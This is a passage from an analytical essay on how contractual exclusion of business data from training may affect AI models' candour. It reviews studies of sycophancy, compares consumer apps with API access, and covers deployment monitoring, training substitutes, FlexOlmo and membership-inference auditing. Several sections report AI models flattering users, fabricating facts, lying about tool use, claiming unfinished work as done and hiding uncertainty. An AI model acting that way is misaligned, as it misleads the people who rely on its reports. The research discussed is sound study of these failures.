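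The comparison between warm and cold replies suggests that when contracts exclude businesses' data from training, losing their prompts may matter less than losing their reactions. Models trained on the same consumer prompts were more or less accurate depending on the replies that researchers paired with those prompts. A developer can therefore teach candor with consumers' questions if it writes the replies carefully, but letting consumers' reactions select the replies may reward warmth, as Meta did with heart reactions, and could cause some of the same errors. Meta did not measure whether its more cheerful models agreed with more false beliefs, so whether this kind of selection causes those errors remains untested.

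## Evidence on behavior in professional settings

If the earlier argument is right, models carry behavior learned from consumer data into professional work. A developer with both consumer and business data could test this directly, but nobody has published such a test. The available studies each cover part of the question.

### The decisive experiment

The experiment would train two versions of one base model, one on consumer interactions and the other on business interactions. Both would get the same amount of data, the same training method and the same system prompt. Professionals would grade their answers to the same work tasks without knowing which version wrote which answer. If the consumer-trained version more often told accountants that a faulty ledger was in order, and the gap persisted when the developer repeated the training, that would be strong evidence for the conclusion. If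 accountants graded enough answers and found no gap, the conclusion would probably be wrong, at least for ledgers.

How many answers are enough depends on the size of the gap. Suppose one version fails at a rate p and the other at a rate q. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version must complete about this many tasks:

7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

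Detecting a difference between failure rates of 30% and 40% takes about 350 tasks for each version, but detecting one between 30% and 32% takes about 8,400, which would require a lot of accountants' time.

Training one version only on consumer data and the other only on business data would exaggerate the effect of the exclusions, because real training pools contain some professional work. To measure that effect, a developer would compare a version trained on its actual pool with one trained on a mix that matches how people use the model. In the earlier invented example, professional work made up 30% of the first dataset and 55% of the second.

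Contracts that prohibit training on most business data also make it hard to test how that data would affect a model's behavior. A developer would need customers to opt in, and those customers might not be typical. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the effect of the setting in which people give preferences as an open question.

Some published experiments resemble half of the design. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on people's preferences with models without this tuning. Participants consistently preferred the tuned models, which wrote longer answers and scored higher on ten-point scales for sycophancy (by 0.50 points) and relationship-seeking (by 0.63 points). These results fit the argument's prediction for consumer feedback, but the study did not include a model tuned on professionals' preferences.

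For the professional half, the closest example comes from creative writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had AI models and graduates of leading US writing programs imitate 50 award-winning authors. Readers compared the excerpts without knowing who had written them. The readers were 28 trained writers and 516 other people with a college education. Converting the reported odds ratios into percentages gives the share of comparisons that the AI won on writing quality:

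| How the AI learned the style | Trained writers chose the AI | General readers chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples in the prompt | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuning on the author's complete works | 58% | 70% |

General readers liked prose that trained writers mostly rejected, so a developer that listened only to general readers would have seen little wrong with it. Fine-tuning the models on professional work then made their prose appeal to trained writers too, partly by removing clichés. This shows that the right professional data can fix a fault that lay readers don't notice. But the fault was stylistic, the models date from 2024, and finished books don't record how a writer reacted to a model's mistakes.

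### What professionals prefer

Business feedback would teach a model different behavior than consumer feedback only if professionals and consumers reacted differently to the same answers. They might do so partly because they notice different things.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-5.6's replies to people who described their troubles on Reddit. Clinically trained raters and lay raters judged whether each reply endorsed the user's own account of what had happened and who was to blame. By majority vote, the lay raters caught 60% of the endorsing replies that both clinically trained raters had identified, and wrongly flagged 14% of the replies that did not endorse the user's account.

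Consumer ratings would be a weak defense against this kind of agreement because people can't penalize a fault they don't see. However, two language models scoring the same behavior agreed substantially with the clinically trained raters. A developer might therefore get some of the missing expertise from an automated judge with good instructions, without any business data.

Preferences also vary by profession in *Scale Showdown*, a ranking in which contributors use various models for free and sometimes choose between two answers. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, analyzed 108,176 of these comparisons for Scale, a company that sells AI training data. A person's profession helped predict which model they would choose, even after the researchers accounted for the topic. In coding comparisons, software engineers rated Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models more highly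 than other people did.

The overall effect was small, though. The test statistic, 304.65, is twice the improvement in the log-likelihood of everyone's choices. If the test used all 108,176 comparisons, accounting for profession improved the average prediction by about as much as raising the probability given to the actual choice from 60% to 60.08%. Professionals also asked harder questions. Gu and colleagues rated more than half of lawyers' legal questions and medical workers' medical questions as highly difficult. Some of the difference in preferences may therefore come from what professionals ask rather than how they judge the answers.

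Presentation can sway professionals too. For *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who compared models on their own medical questions. Only 153 came with a reason, and about a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, while about a fifth concerned accuracy. Answers with more bold text did better even after the researchers accounted for which model had written them. The researchers warn that clinicians may have favored answers that were persuasive but wrong. Training on such preferences could teach a model to give thorough answers, but also answers that only look thorough.

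In some studies, experts and lay people agree. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and general users both rated AI answers above therapists' answers. But in *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), lay readers consistently preferred AI explanations that scored lower on a checklist drawn from expert advice. Experts' own ratings of the same explanations might have differed from the checklist scores.

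A model's own judgments can also resemble those of lay people. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) gave eight models questions about contracts that other researchers had asked lay people and legal professionals from elite law schools. Most of the models gave answers closer to those of the lay people. They rated hidden fees as unfair but predicted that courts would enforce them. The study assigned the models personas, so the result may not apply to a model that a law firm asks to review a contract.

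These studies make it plausible that professionals' feedback would change what a model learns, particularly about faults that take expertise to notice. None of them measures how often professionals prefer the more agreeable of two answers, so the 35% in the earlier example remains unsupported.

### Sycophancy in consumer apps and APIs

Companies often serve the same model to consumers through an app and to businesses through an API. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compared the two routes for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, using 57,000 responses to posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

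The researchers measured social sycophancy, which means protecting a user's self-image when criticism is due. They divided it into four forms:

- validation: affirming the user's perspective or behavior
- indirectness: softening criticism or advice
- framing: accepting the user's description of the situation
- moral sycophancy: telling each side of the same conflict that they were not at fault

Each cell below gives the rate through the API, then the rate in the consumer app.

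| Model | All four forms | Framing | Moral sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% → 81.6% | 62.8% → 92.7% | 20.4% → 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% → 63.8% | 44.9% → 59.9% | 22.1% → 38.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% → 57.4% | 63.4% → 58.9% | 11.1% → 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% → 60.5% | 62.0% → 63.1% | 82.3% → 43.0% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic overall in the app than through the API. The largest increase in odds was in ChatGPT's acceptance of a user's framing, which rose from about 1.7 to 1 through the API to about 12.8 to 1 in the app, an odds ratio of about 7.56. DeepSeek's moral sycophancy fell from 82.3% through the API to 43% in the app.

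The moral sycophancy results are more reliable than the framing results. For moral sycophancy, the researchers asked each model for a one-word verdict on both versions of a conflict and counted the pairs in which it cleared both people. For framing, they used GPT-4o as the judge, and it agreed poorly with human raters. In a sample of 100 responses, GPT-4o found sycophantic framing in 53, while the two human raters found it in 31 and 36. GPT-4o judged both the app and API responses, so the gap between them may still be real, but its exact size is doubtful.

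Both routes used nominally the same model, with the same training, so differences in training data cannot explain the gap unless a company quietly served different versions. The results are therefore not good evidence that consumer data make models sycophantic. Apps also come with their own system prompts, memory features and safety filters, and they may route a request to another model. Klem and Peters could not see these layers or test them one at a time.

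A system prompt can change a model's behavior considerably without any training. Chi and colleagues told GPT-5.6 that it was either the user's close friend or their licensed therapist. Both instructions made it more soothing than its default. As a friend, it endorsed people's accounts more often and offered fewer alternative views, while as a therapist it did the reverse. An accounting firm that uses an API can write its own instructions, so it may avoid some of the behavior that consumers see in the app.

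The API results are still a concern for businesses because models accepted users' framing in 45% to 63% of responses, as classified by GPT-4o. Consumer data may have contributed, but so may pretraining or the models that wrote the training examples. The posts were also about friends and family rather than work. Klem and Peters did not test the business-plan chat apps that many office workers use, and the instructions in those apps may differ from those in the consumer app.

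The pattern may not hold for other kinds of sycophancy either. Klem and Peters found only one earlier comparison of apps and APIs, in which Kirgis and colleagues measured open praise in 20-turn conversations. GPT-4o praised users more intensely through the API than in ChatGPT, and GPT-5 showed almost no difference.

### Separating conduct from skill

Tests of professional work often measure a model's skill and its behavior together. If a model tells an accountant that a ledger with a duplicate rent entry is in order, it may have lacked the skill to notice the duplicate, or it may have noticed and not said so. Training on more bookkeeping examples might improve the model's skill without making it more candid.

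One way to separate them is to compare a model's answer with its reasoning, the working text that many models write before they answer. OpenAI does this in Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. An automated grader reads the reasoning as well as the reply and checks for several kinds of dishonesty, including:

- hiding uncertainty that appears in the reasoning
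- claiming to have finished work that is unfinished
- lying about the use of tools
- making up facts

These failures are rare per reply but add up over many. In ChatGPT use, the grader found fabricated facts in about 268 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.2. In 35 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4, it found "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for information. An accountant might then trust a figure because it seems to come from a source.

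Those rates combine work and private use, so they do not describe professional settings specifically. Williams and colleagues also estimated rates of misconduct in about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex for work. But employees of an AI company are unlikely to use a model the way staff at a hospital or law firm would, and the study did not compare models trained on different data.

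The method also covers only some of the conduct a firm would care about. The published categories concentrate on honesty and harmful content, and none is specifically about keeping one client's figures out of another client's file or following an instruction to check a ledger without changing it. A model could do well in every category and still be careless with confidential documents.

### Predicting ChatGPT's failures from public chats

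Exclusions could affect professional work even if they had no effect on training. Developers look for failures in real conversations. If they can't use business conversations for this, they may miss failures that occur mainly at work.

OpenAI tested how well one set of conversations can stand in for another. In June 2026, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, whose users agreed in 2023 and 2024 to make their conversations public. The test had three steps:

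1. They took about 100,000 WildChat conversations and removed the final reply from each.
2. They had each of five recent OpenAI models write a new final reply.
3. An automated grader counted failures in 19 categories, and they compared the rates with those in actual ChatGPT use.

Prediction error was measured by dividing the larger of the predicted and actual failure rates by the smaller. If the actual rate is 30 failures per 100,000 replies, predictions of 10 and 90 are both off by a factor of three. Predictions from WildChat were typically off by about a factor of three. That is fairly good for conversations more than two years old, since the failure rates ranged from a few per million replies to several per thousand.

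The predictions were much worse for the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks over many steps. These categories included calculator hacking, lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. Raw errors in the six were about 37 times larger than in the rest. An error factor cannot be below 1, so if that figure and the threefold one were both plain averages, the overall average would be above 12. A few very large errors probably account for the 37-fold difference.

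Sheahan and Carroll attribute the weakness to WildChat's contents. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and few involved anything like an agent's work. This gap in the test data is not evidence about training, because the researchers did not train any model on WildChat. They only changed which conversations the finished models replied to.

The missing conversations may not fully explain WildChat's misses on agentic failures, some of which may come from unrealistic tools rather than unrepresentative users. Williams and colleagues ran the same kind of test with OpenAI's own recent conversations and still underestimated GPT-5.4's calculator hacking by a factor of 21. They traced most of that error to differences between the test setup and the live product. They estimate that if the test had reproduced the product perfectly, the largest remaining error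 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

### Failures in excluded conversations

OpenAI's ChatGPT data are a better guide than WildChat, but they leave out most business use. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex, Temporary Chats and employees' conversations. For technical reasons, they also excluded any conversation with an attached file. An accountant's conversation about an uploaded ledger would therefore be missing from the main analysis, even on a personal plan with training turned on.

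The "actual" failure rates in the WildChat test came from ChatGPT rather than Codex, so a prediction could match them closely and still be wrong for a bank's automated workflows. Suppose a model misrepresents finished work in 10 of every 100,000 consumer replies and 100 of every 100,000 business replies, with equal numbers of each. The overall rate is 55 per 100,000, but a developer that samples only consumer replies would see 10 and have little reason to look for a problem it could otherwise fix.

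A promise not to train on data doesn't necessarily rule out testing with it or monitoring it for misuse. Whether a developer may use business traffic to study candor depends on the rest of the contract. Under zero data retention, there may be no stored conversations to study.

Developers can fill some of the gap with simulations. For the Codex sessions, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the responses to an agent's tool calls. They gave it copies of the original code, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services. Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. The simulated session passed as the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, about what guessing would produce. The method still needs real sessions to start from, which in this case came from OpenAI's staff.

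A business could also run the test on its own conversations by calling the model through an API. It would usually lack the model's full reasoning, which makes some failures harder to spot. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld the reasoning from the grader, the average error for dishonesty and similar failures rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A firm would therefore still need the developer's help to check whether a model conceals uncertainty about a ledger.

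## What developers train on instead of customer data

Premise 4 was that nothing else replaces the data that contracts and opt-outs remove. A record of real business use can contain four kinds of information:

- the task, such as a ledger and a request to check it
- a good answer, such as one that points out the duplicate rent
- a person's reaction to a faulty answer
- how often each task and each mistake occurs

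Developers have several substitutes for customer data. Each supplies some of the same information, but each is skewed in its own way because only certain people or organizations contribute to it.

### Employees

A developer can train on its own staff's use of its products without using customer data. GitHub says that training on Microsoft employees' interactions raised acceptance rates in several programming languages, though it gave no figures. It also planned to add its own employees' data.

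Data from employees' own use is the substitute closest to real business use. The employees have real deadlines, and they delete bad code that Copilot suggests, so the data contain their reactions as well as their tasks. A Microsoft engineer who maintains an old billing system probably works more like a bank's programmer than a hobbyist does.

Data from a software company's own staff is limited by who works there. Its accountants and lawyers could contribute as well as its programmers, but it has no hospital wards or bank branches. GitHub argued that real-world data could improve its models for "a more diverse range of use cases", and used this to justify also training on individual customers' interactions. The company had an interest in making that argument, but it would have needed outsiders' data less if its own staff used the models in the same range of ways. Acceptance rates also measure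 whether programmers found a suggestion useful, not whether the model was candid about its faults.

### Paid professionals

Developers also pay accountants, doctors and other professionals to write tasks and grade answers, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. Because a developer chooses what to commission, it can fill specific gaps in its training data. If the data has no bank reconciliations, for example, the developer can order 500. Professional graders can also penalize mistakes that a lay user would miss, such as failing to catch a duplicate rent entry when checking a ledger.

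An accountant who invents a ledger for a training task knows where the mistake is, and the invented ledger is probably tidier than a real one. In January 2026, several outlets reported that OpenAI was asking contractors for real work. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that the company and its training-data supplier, Handshake AI, asked for files from past or current jobs, along with the original requests for that work. Storyboard18 lists the file types as Word documents, PDFs, presentations, spreadsheets and code repositories.

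These accounts all repeat one Wired report, so they do not corroborate each other. Wired's report was about using the files to evaluate AI agents, while Outlook Business mentions both training and evaluation. The evidence that OpenAI sought such files is therefore stronger than the evidence that it trained models on them.

Either use raises a confidentiality problem, because the contractor often doesn't own the work. OpenAI told contractors to remove proprietary and personal information before uploading their work and gave them a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to do it. The contractors still had to recognize what was confidential. An intellectual property lawyer quoted in *OpenAI is reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs* (2026) said that OpenAI was "putting itself at great risk".

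Suppose the accountant leaves the firm and uploads the ledger as a sample of past work. The firm's contract with OpenAI would not cover this copy. The accountant may have broken a confidentiality agreement, but the firm would probably never find out. Even if the accountant deleted the client's name, the rent and the date a branch opened could still identify the client.

The problem also affects which files a developer gets. Careful contractors will upload less than careless ones, and people who worked under strict confidentiality rules will probably upload the least. Work from hospitals, banks and law firms would then be scarce in this data for much the same reason that it is scarce in the training pool. A request and its finished file also don't show how anyone reacts to a model's mistakes. To get that feedback, someone has to have a model attempt the task and pay a professional to grade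 the result.

### Customers who share data for free tokens

Some API customers let OpenAI use their data in exchange for free use of its models, under terms described in OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. Sharing is off by default, and only the owner of an organization's account can turn it on, for all projects or selected ones. Eligible customers in the higher usage tiers get up to 1 million free tokens a day on certain larger models and up to 10 million on certain smaller ones. Customers in the lowest two tiers get a quarter of those amounts.

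Because of this program, unattended work such as the overnight invoice runs might be rare in the training pool rather than wholly absent.

OpenAI's offer of free tokens for shared data mostly attracts small customers, however. A startup that sends 800,000 tokens a day to the larger models could pay nothing for them. A company that sends 200 million would get only 0.5% of them free and would have to share everything from the projects it enrolled. Enterprise customers and those with zero data retention cannot share inputs and outputs. OpenAI asks participants to leave out sensitive, confidential or proprietary information, which rules out most real ledgers. The free tokens do not cover tool use, so customers have less reason to share agentic work.

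Under a separate offer, OpenAI lets customers run up to seven evaluations a week for free if they share them with the company. Evaluations are tests customers write to check a model's answers, and they may be more informative than ordinary traffic because they show what the customer counts as a good answer. For example, an accounting firm might share a test that fails any answer that overlooks a duplicate payment. If the firm had invented the entries, OpenAI would learn the firm's standard without seeing a client's books.

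### Simulated workplaces

A simulated workplace is a software copy of an office in which a model can practice. For the ledger, reinforcement learning might go like this:

1. The developer sets up an accounting program, an email inbox and a folder of invented invoices, and plants a duplicate rent payment.
2. The model receives a request to check the ledger without changing it, then opens files and sends messages.
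3. A checking program tests whether the model reported the duplicate and left the ledger alone.
4. The result becomes the reward, and the developer repeats the exercise with thousands of variations.

Simulated tasks train conduct as well as skill, because a checker can penalize a model that corrects the ledger without telling anyone or claims to have read an invoice it never opened. They can also include situations too dangerous to try on a client.

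A simulation does not show how often things happen in real offices. Suppose the developer plants duplicate entries in half the ledgers, and the trained model flags 90% of the faulty ledgers and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. In the simulation, 90% of its warnings are correct. If only 2% of a real firm's ledgers contain duplicates, the model will produce an average of 1.8 correct warnings and 9.8 false ones per 100 ledgers, so only about 16% of its warnings will be correct. The firm's staff might soon stop reading them.

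Simulated people are also only as realistic as designers can make them, which is why Cursor prefers real users. Simulated computers can depend on real data too, as OpenAI's simulated Codex sessions did. To copy a bank's systems equally convincingly, a developer would need the kind of material that the bank's contract may keep from it.

### Written standards

A developer can also write down how a model should behave and use the text to choose the answers it trains on. OpenAI's main document of this kind is the Model Spec. The October 2026 version has five underlying values, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces as a guide for situations that instructions do not cover:

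- faithfulness to human intent
- harm minimization
- honesty and transparency
- human agency
- care

Care includes following relevant professional norms and doing work that people can rely on, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The model should also approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and it should not infer such a request from what it thinks the person wants to hear. For example, it should not give an accountant good news about a ledger just because the accountant is plainly hoping for it.

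*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) points out that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that hints in the conversation can change the defaults for tone and style, but only explicit instructions can change those for truthfulness and objectivity. Neither users nor developers can override the hard safety rules.

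Anthropic's constitution puts more emphasis on character and less on rules. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document to create synthetic data and rank responses. For example, a model could write a conversation in which an assistant finds a duplicate rent entry in a ledger, then rank a candid reply above a flattering one, without using any customer's records or preferences.

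A modest amount of such training could offset a skew in user feedback. In the earlier invented example, the agreeable answer won 52.5% of comparisons in the training pool and would have won 46.25% if the pool had matched actual use. Suppose the developer replaces a share w of those comparisons with judgments based on a written standard, and these favor the agreeable answer only 20% of the time. The agreeable answer then wins this share overall:

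(1 − w) × 52.5% + w × 20%

This equals 46.25% when w is about 0.19. Replacing about a fifth of the users' judgments would therefore change the average as much as restoring all the missing business feedback. For candor, this is the strongest argument against premise 4, because candor is easy to describe and applies to nearly every profession.

The calculation assumes that the judge applies the standard correctly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that automated judges can reward avoiding corrections when their instructions emphasize social harmony. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully reflect the Spec, partly because training can accidentally teach contrary behavior and a model can learn the right answers for the wrong reasons. It also notes that real use includes unusual situations that "only show up at scale". A developer that cannot study business conversations may not discover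 which situations its standard fails to cover.

Writing a good standard is difficult. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticizes many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which leaves the model without guidance on hard cases. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, find that developers have little independent guidance on writing such standards.

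User preferences still have some influence. OpenAI revises the Spec partly in response to public feedback and problems it finds in development. The October version drops most of the detailed style guidance and lets style adapt to what people prefer. If most of the evidence about those preferences comes from consumers, their habits could keep shaping the model's default tone even if its standard of honesty stays fixed.

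### Fine-tuning for one customer

A business can benefit from its own data without contributing it to the model everyone uses. In customer-specific fine-tuning, the business supplies examples of its work, and the developer uses them to adjust a separate version of the model for it. The accounting firm could submit past ledgers with its senior accountants' corrections. In reinforcement fine-tuning, it would instead supply a way to score the model's answers.

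By default, OpenAI does not use customers' fine-tuning data to improve its general models. Customers can choose to share the data, and those who share it for reinforcement fine-tuning pay less to use the resulting model.

Training a model on a firm's own files is the most direct replacement for missing business data, since the examples come from the organization that will use the model. But it helps only firms with enough good examples and the staff to prepare them. The model would also pick up bad habits from the old files, such as softening criticism of important clients. And each firm has to train its own version to handle problems they all share, such as duplicate payments, because training one firm's version doesn't change the others.

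### FlexOlmo

FlexOlmo (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) is an experimental design from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities that lets organizations improve a shared model without handing over their data. It is a mixture of experts, a model in which some layers contain several parallel networks, called experts. A router chooses which experts process each token.

Usually a developer trains all the experts together on pooled data. In FlexOlmo, each owner trains one separately:

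1. The developer trains a model on public text and gives every owner a copy.
2. The owner adds a second expert, which starts out identical to the public one. It trains the new expert on its own data and leaves the public expert and the rest of the copied model unchanged.
3. The owner also trains a router vector, a list of numbers that represents the kind of text its expert handles.
4. The owner sends back the expert and its vector but keeps the data.
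5. The developer combines the experts, without having to train them together.

During an owner's training, its expert competes only with the public one. The model prefers the owner's expert when

rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r₀ · x

Here x is the current token, rᵢ and r₀ are the router vectors of the owner's expert and the public expert, and the dot product measures how well each matches the token. Because bᵢ is negative, the owner's expert must beat the public expert by a margin, which matters later when it competes with other owners' experts that it wasn't trained with. Every expert was trained alongside the same unchanged public model, so the experts can also work together. To withdraw an owner's contribution, the developer deletes the expert and its vector.

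Shi and colleagues tested a model with one expert trained on public data and seven trained on stand-ins for private data, such as news, code and Reddit posts. The middle column below gives the best score any of the seven specialist models achieved on its own.

| Test | Public model | Best specialist | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 42.4 | 41.8 | 52.4 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
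| Coding | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 55.9 | 56.5 | 60.4 |

Shi and colleagues put the average improvement over the public model at 41%, but the averages in the table amount to a gain of about 24%. Much of that gain comes from mathematics and coding, where the public model could do very little. The specialists also show a risk of training on only one owner's data. The coding specialist's broad-knowledge score fell from 55.9 to 29.5, although it trained on far more text than a business would normally use for fine-tuning.

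In a smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo kept the data apart and averaged 47.8, moderately below the 51.5 averaged by a conventional mixture of experts that had access to all the data and used twice as much computation. With the same amount of computation as FlexOlmo, the conventional model averaged 46.3. When the researchers removed the news expert from the full FlexOlmo model, news writing got worse, but performance on unrelated tasks barely changed.

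Sharing an expert can still reveal some of its training data. Shi and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematics documents and made ten attempts to reproduce what came next. They recovered 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% from a model that had never trained on that data. For sensitive data, they recommend differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the weights.

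FlexOlmo shows that a model can gain knowledge and skill from data its developer never sees. The experiment did not test candor or any other behavior, and the expert modules learned from documents rather than from people's reactions to a model. In principle, data owners could train expert modules on those reactions too.

### A hospital's discharge workflow

Suppose a hospital uses a model to prepare patients to go home. The model reads each patient's record, compares their medicines before and after the stay, drafts a letter to the family doctor and writes instructions for the patient. The hospital uses an API with zero data retention, so the developer has no records of this work to train on.

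| What the model should do | Written standard | Simulation | What real use adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the same blood thinner listed under two names | Easy to state | Can plant duplicates and check | How often they occur and how staff record them |
| Wait for a doctor's approval before sending the letter | Easy to state | Can check whether it waited | What staff do when no doctor is free |
| Warn staff about possible problems without overwhelming them | Only in general terms | Depends on assumptions about staff | Which warnings they ignore |
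| Write instructions the patient can follow | Only in general terms | Can use simulated patients | What patients misunderstand at home |

For the first two duties, the substitutes are probably good enough to make premise 4 false. Paid pharmacists could write realistic medicine lists, and a simulation could penalize the model for sending any letter without approval. The hospital could reinforce the approval rule in its own instructions to the model. That might be necessary for some actions, because Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's October revision lets users explicitly override the Spec's rule on controlling and communicating side effects. A hurried doctor could otherwise tell the model to update a medicine list without reporting the changes.

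Warnings are harder, because the right number depends on how people respond to them. Suppose a missed problem costs 1 unit and each interruption costs 0.02. A warning is worthwhile when

chance that the problem is real × chance that staff act on the warning > 0.02

If simulated nurses act on every warning, the model should give a warning whenever the chance of a problem exceeds 2%. On a busy ward where staff act on one warning in five, the threshold is 10%. A model trained in the simulation would give many warnings that are not worth the interruption, and staff might then ignore even more of them.

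The developer doesn't need patients' records to correct this. The hospital can measure how often staff act on warnings and put a suitable threshold in its instructions. Once someone notices a norm, they can usually write it down or build it into a simulation, so the lasting gap is in norms that nobody has noticed. For instance, nurses on one ward might write "family aware" when a relative will manage the medicines. A model that took the phrase to mean only that someone had told the family could address the medication instructions to a patient who cannot follow them.

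No published standard would cover a ward's private shorthand, and a nurse from another hospital paid to write training examples would not think to include it. The phrase would come up when a nurse corrected the model's draft. The hospital could use that correction to fine-tune its own version, but its contract would prevent the developer from seeing it, so the general model would make the same kind of mistake on the next ward with its own shorthand.

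## Testing from outside whether excluded data were used

A hospital whose contract bars a developer from training on its discharge records cannot inspect the training data to check that they were excluded. But it can query the finished model and use the model's behavior to judge whether the records were in the training set, a test called membership inference. If such a test showed that a developer had trained on data it had promised to exclude, premise 1 would fail for those data.

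### The test and its errors

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) attacked classifiers from commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's. They trained a second model to tell from a classifier's answers whether it had been trained on a given record. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, and they found that such classifiers could reveal whose records were in the training data.

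To test whether a developer trained a model on a document, statisticians compare two hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that the developer did not use the document, and the alternative is that it did. The tester calculates a score from the model's behavior and rejects the null hypothesis if the score passes a threshold. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, set up their tests this way so that they flag a document as suspected training data only when the evidence is strong enough.

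Two rates describe how well a test works:

- true positive rate: the share of documents from the training data that the test flags
- false positive rate: the share of other documents that the test flags

The meaning of a positive result also depends on the prior, which is the probability of training before anyone runs the test:

probability after a positive result = (prior × true positive rate) ÷ [prior × true positive rate + (1 − prior) × false positive rate]

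Suppose a tester checks 10,000 documents, of which 1% were in the training data. The test catches 5% of those and has a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 5 of the 100 training documents and 99 of the other 9,900, so only 5 of the 104 flagged documents (about 4.8%) were in the training data. If half of the 10,000 documents had been in the training data, about 83% of the flagged documents would be training documents.

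Researchers often summarize a test by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training document scores higher than a randomly chosen document that wasn't used in training. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Accusing a developer of using excluded data requires a low false positive rate, and a test with a fairly high AUC can still identify very few training documents at that rate.

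### Loss and reference models

The simplest tests rely on the tendency of models to predict their training text slightly better than other text. A model's loss on a document measures how poorly it predicts the tokens:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) ÷ L

A document's loss is the average negative natural log of the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If a line of an accountant's ledger has four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1, its loss is about 1.21. A loss-based test flags documents whose loss is below a threshold. Another test, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least predictable tokens. For the two least predictable tokens in this line, the average is about −1.96, and a higher value would be stronger evidence that the model was trained on the line.

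Low loss can also mean that a text is easy to predict. A model may predict a standard engagement letter well because many firms use nearly the same wording, even if it never trained on this firm's copy.

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, corrects for this with reference models. The tester trains some models with the document and some without it, and records each model's loss on the document. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, give the score as a ratio:

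LiRA score = p_in(loss) ÷ p_out(loss)

Here p_in and p_out are bell curves fitted to the losses of the models trained with and without the document. Suppose the losses average 1.9 with the ledger and 2.0 without it, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the developer's model has a loss of 1.85, the score is about 2.7, which means a loss of 1.85 is about 2.7 times as likely if the developer trained on the ledger as if it did not.

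### Why early results were misleading

To measure a test's error rates, researchers need documents that were in the training data and documents that were not. Because developers rarely publish their training data, many researchers divided documents by date. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia text from before 2017 as training data and text from after 2023 as the comparison. Hayes and colleagues note that several tests reached AUCs of about 0.8 on such datasets.

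A test can succeed on such a dataset by detecting newer events or a different mix of topics. Other researchers showed this by beating the best published tests with simple classifiers that never queried the model. An accounting firm that compared its 2023 ledgers with its 2026 ledgers would face the same problem, because prices, suppliers and tax rates would have changed.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing training text with held-out text from the same collection. Most tests then did little better than guessing. It remained unclear whether the tests were too weak or the models retain too little trace of a single document to detect.

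Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) showed the size of the distortion more clearly in *OLMo-Detect*. They matched training documents to other documents by quality, date and wording where possible, then repeated the tests without the matching. AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, with some rising and others falling. On one set of mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the AUC by 0.29 for a plain loss test but lowered it by 0.31 for a test that adjusts for how well the text compresses. A tester therefore can't correct for a mismatch by assuming it always inflates the result.

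### Stronger tests on single documents

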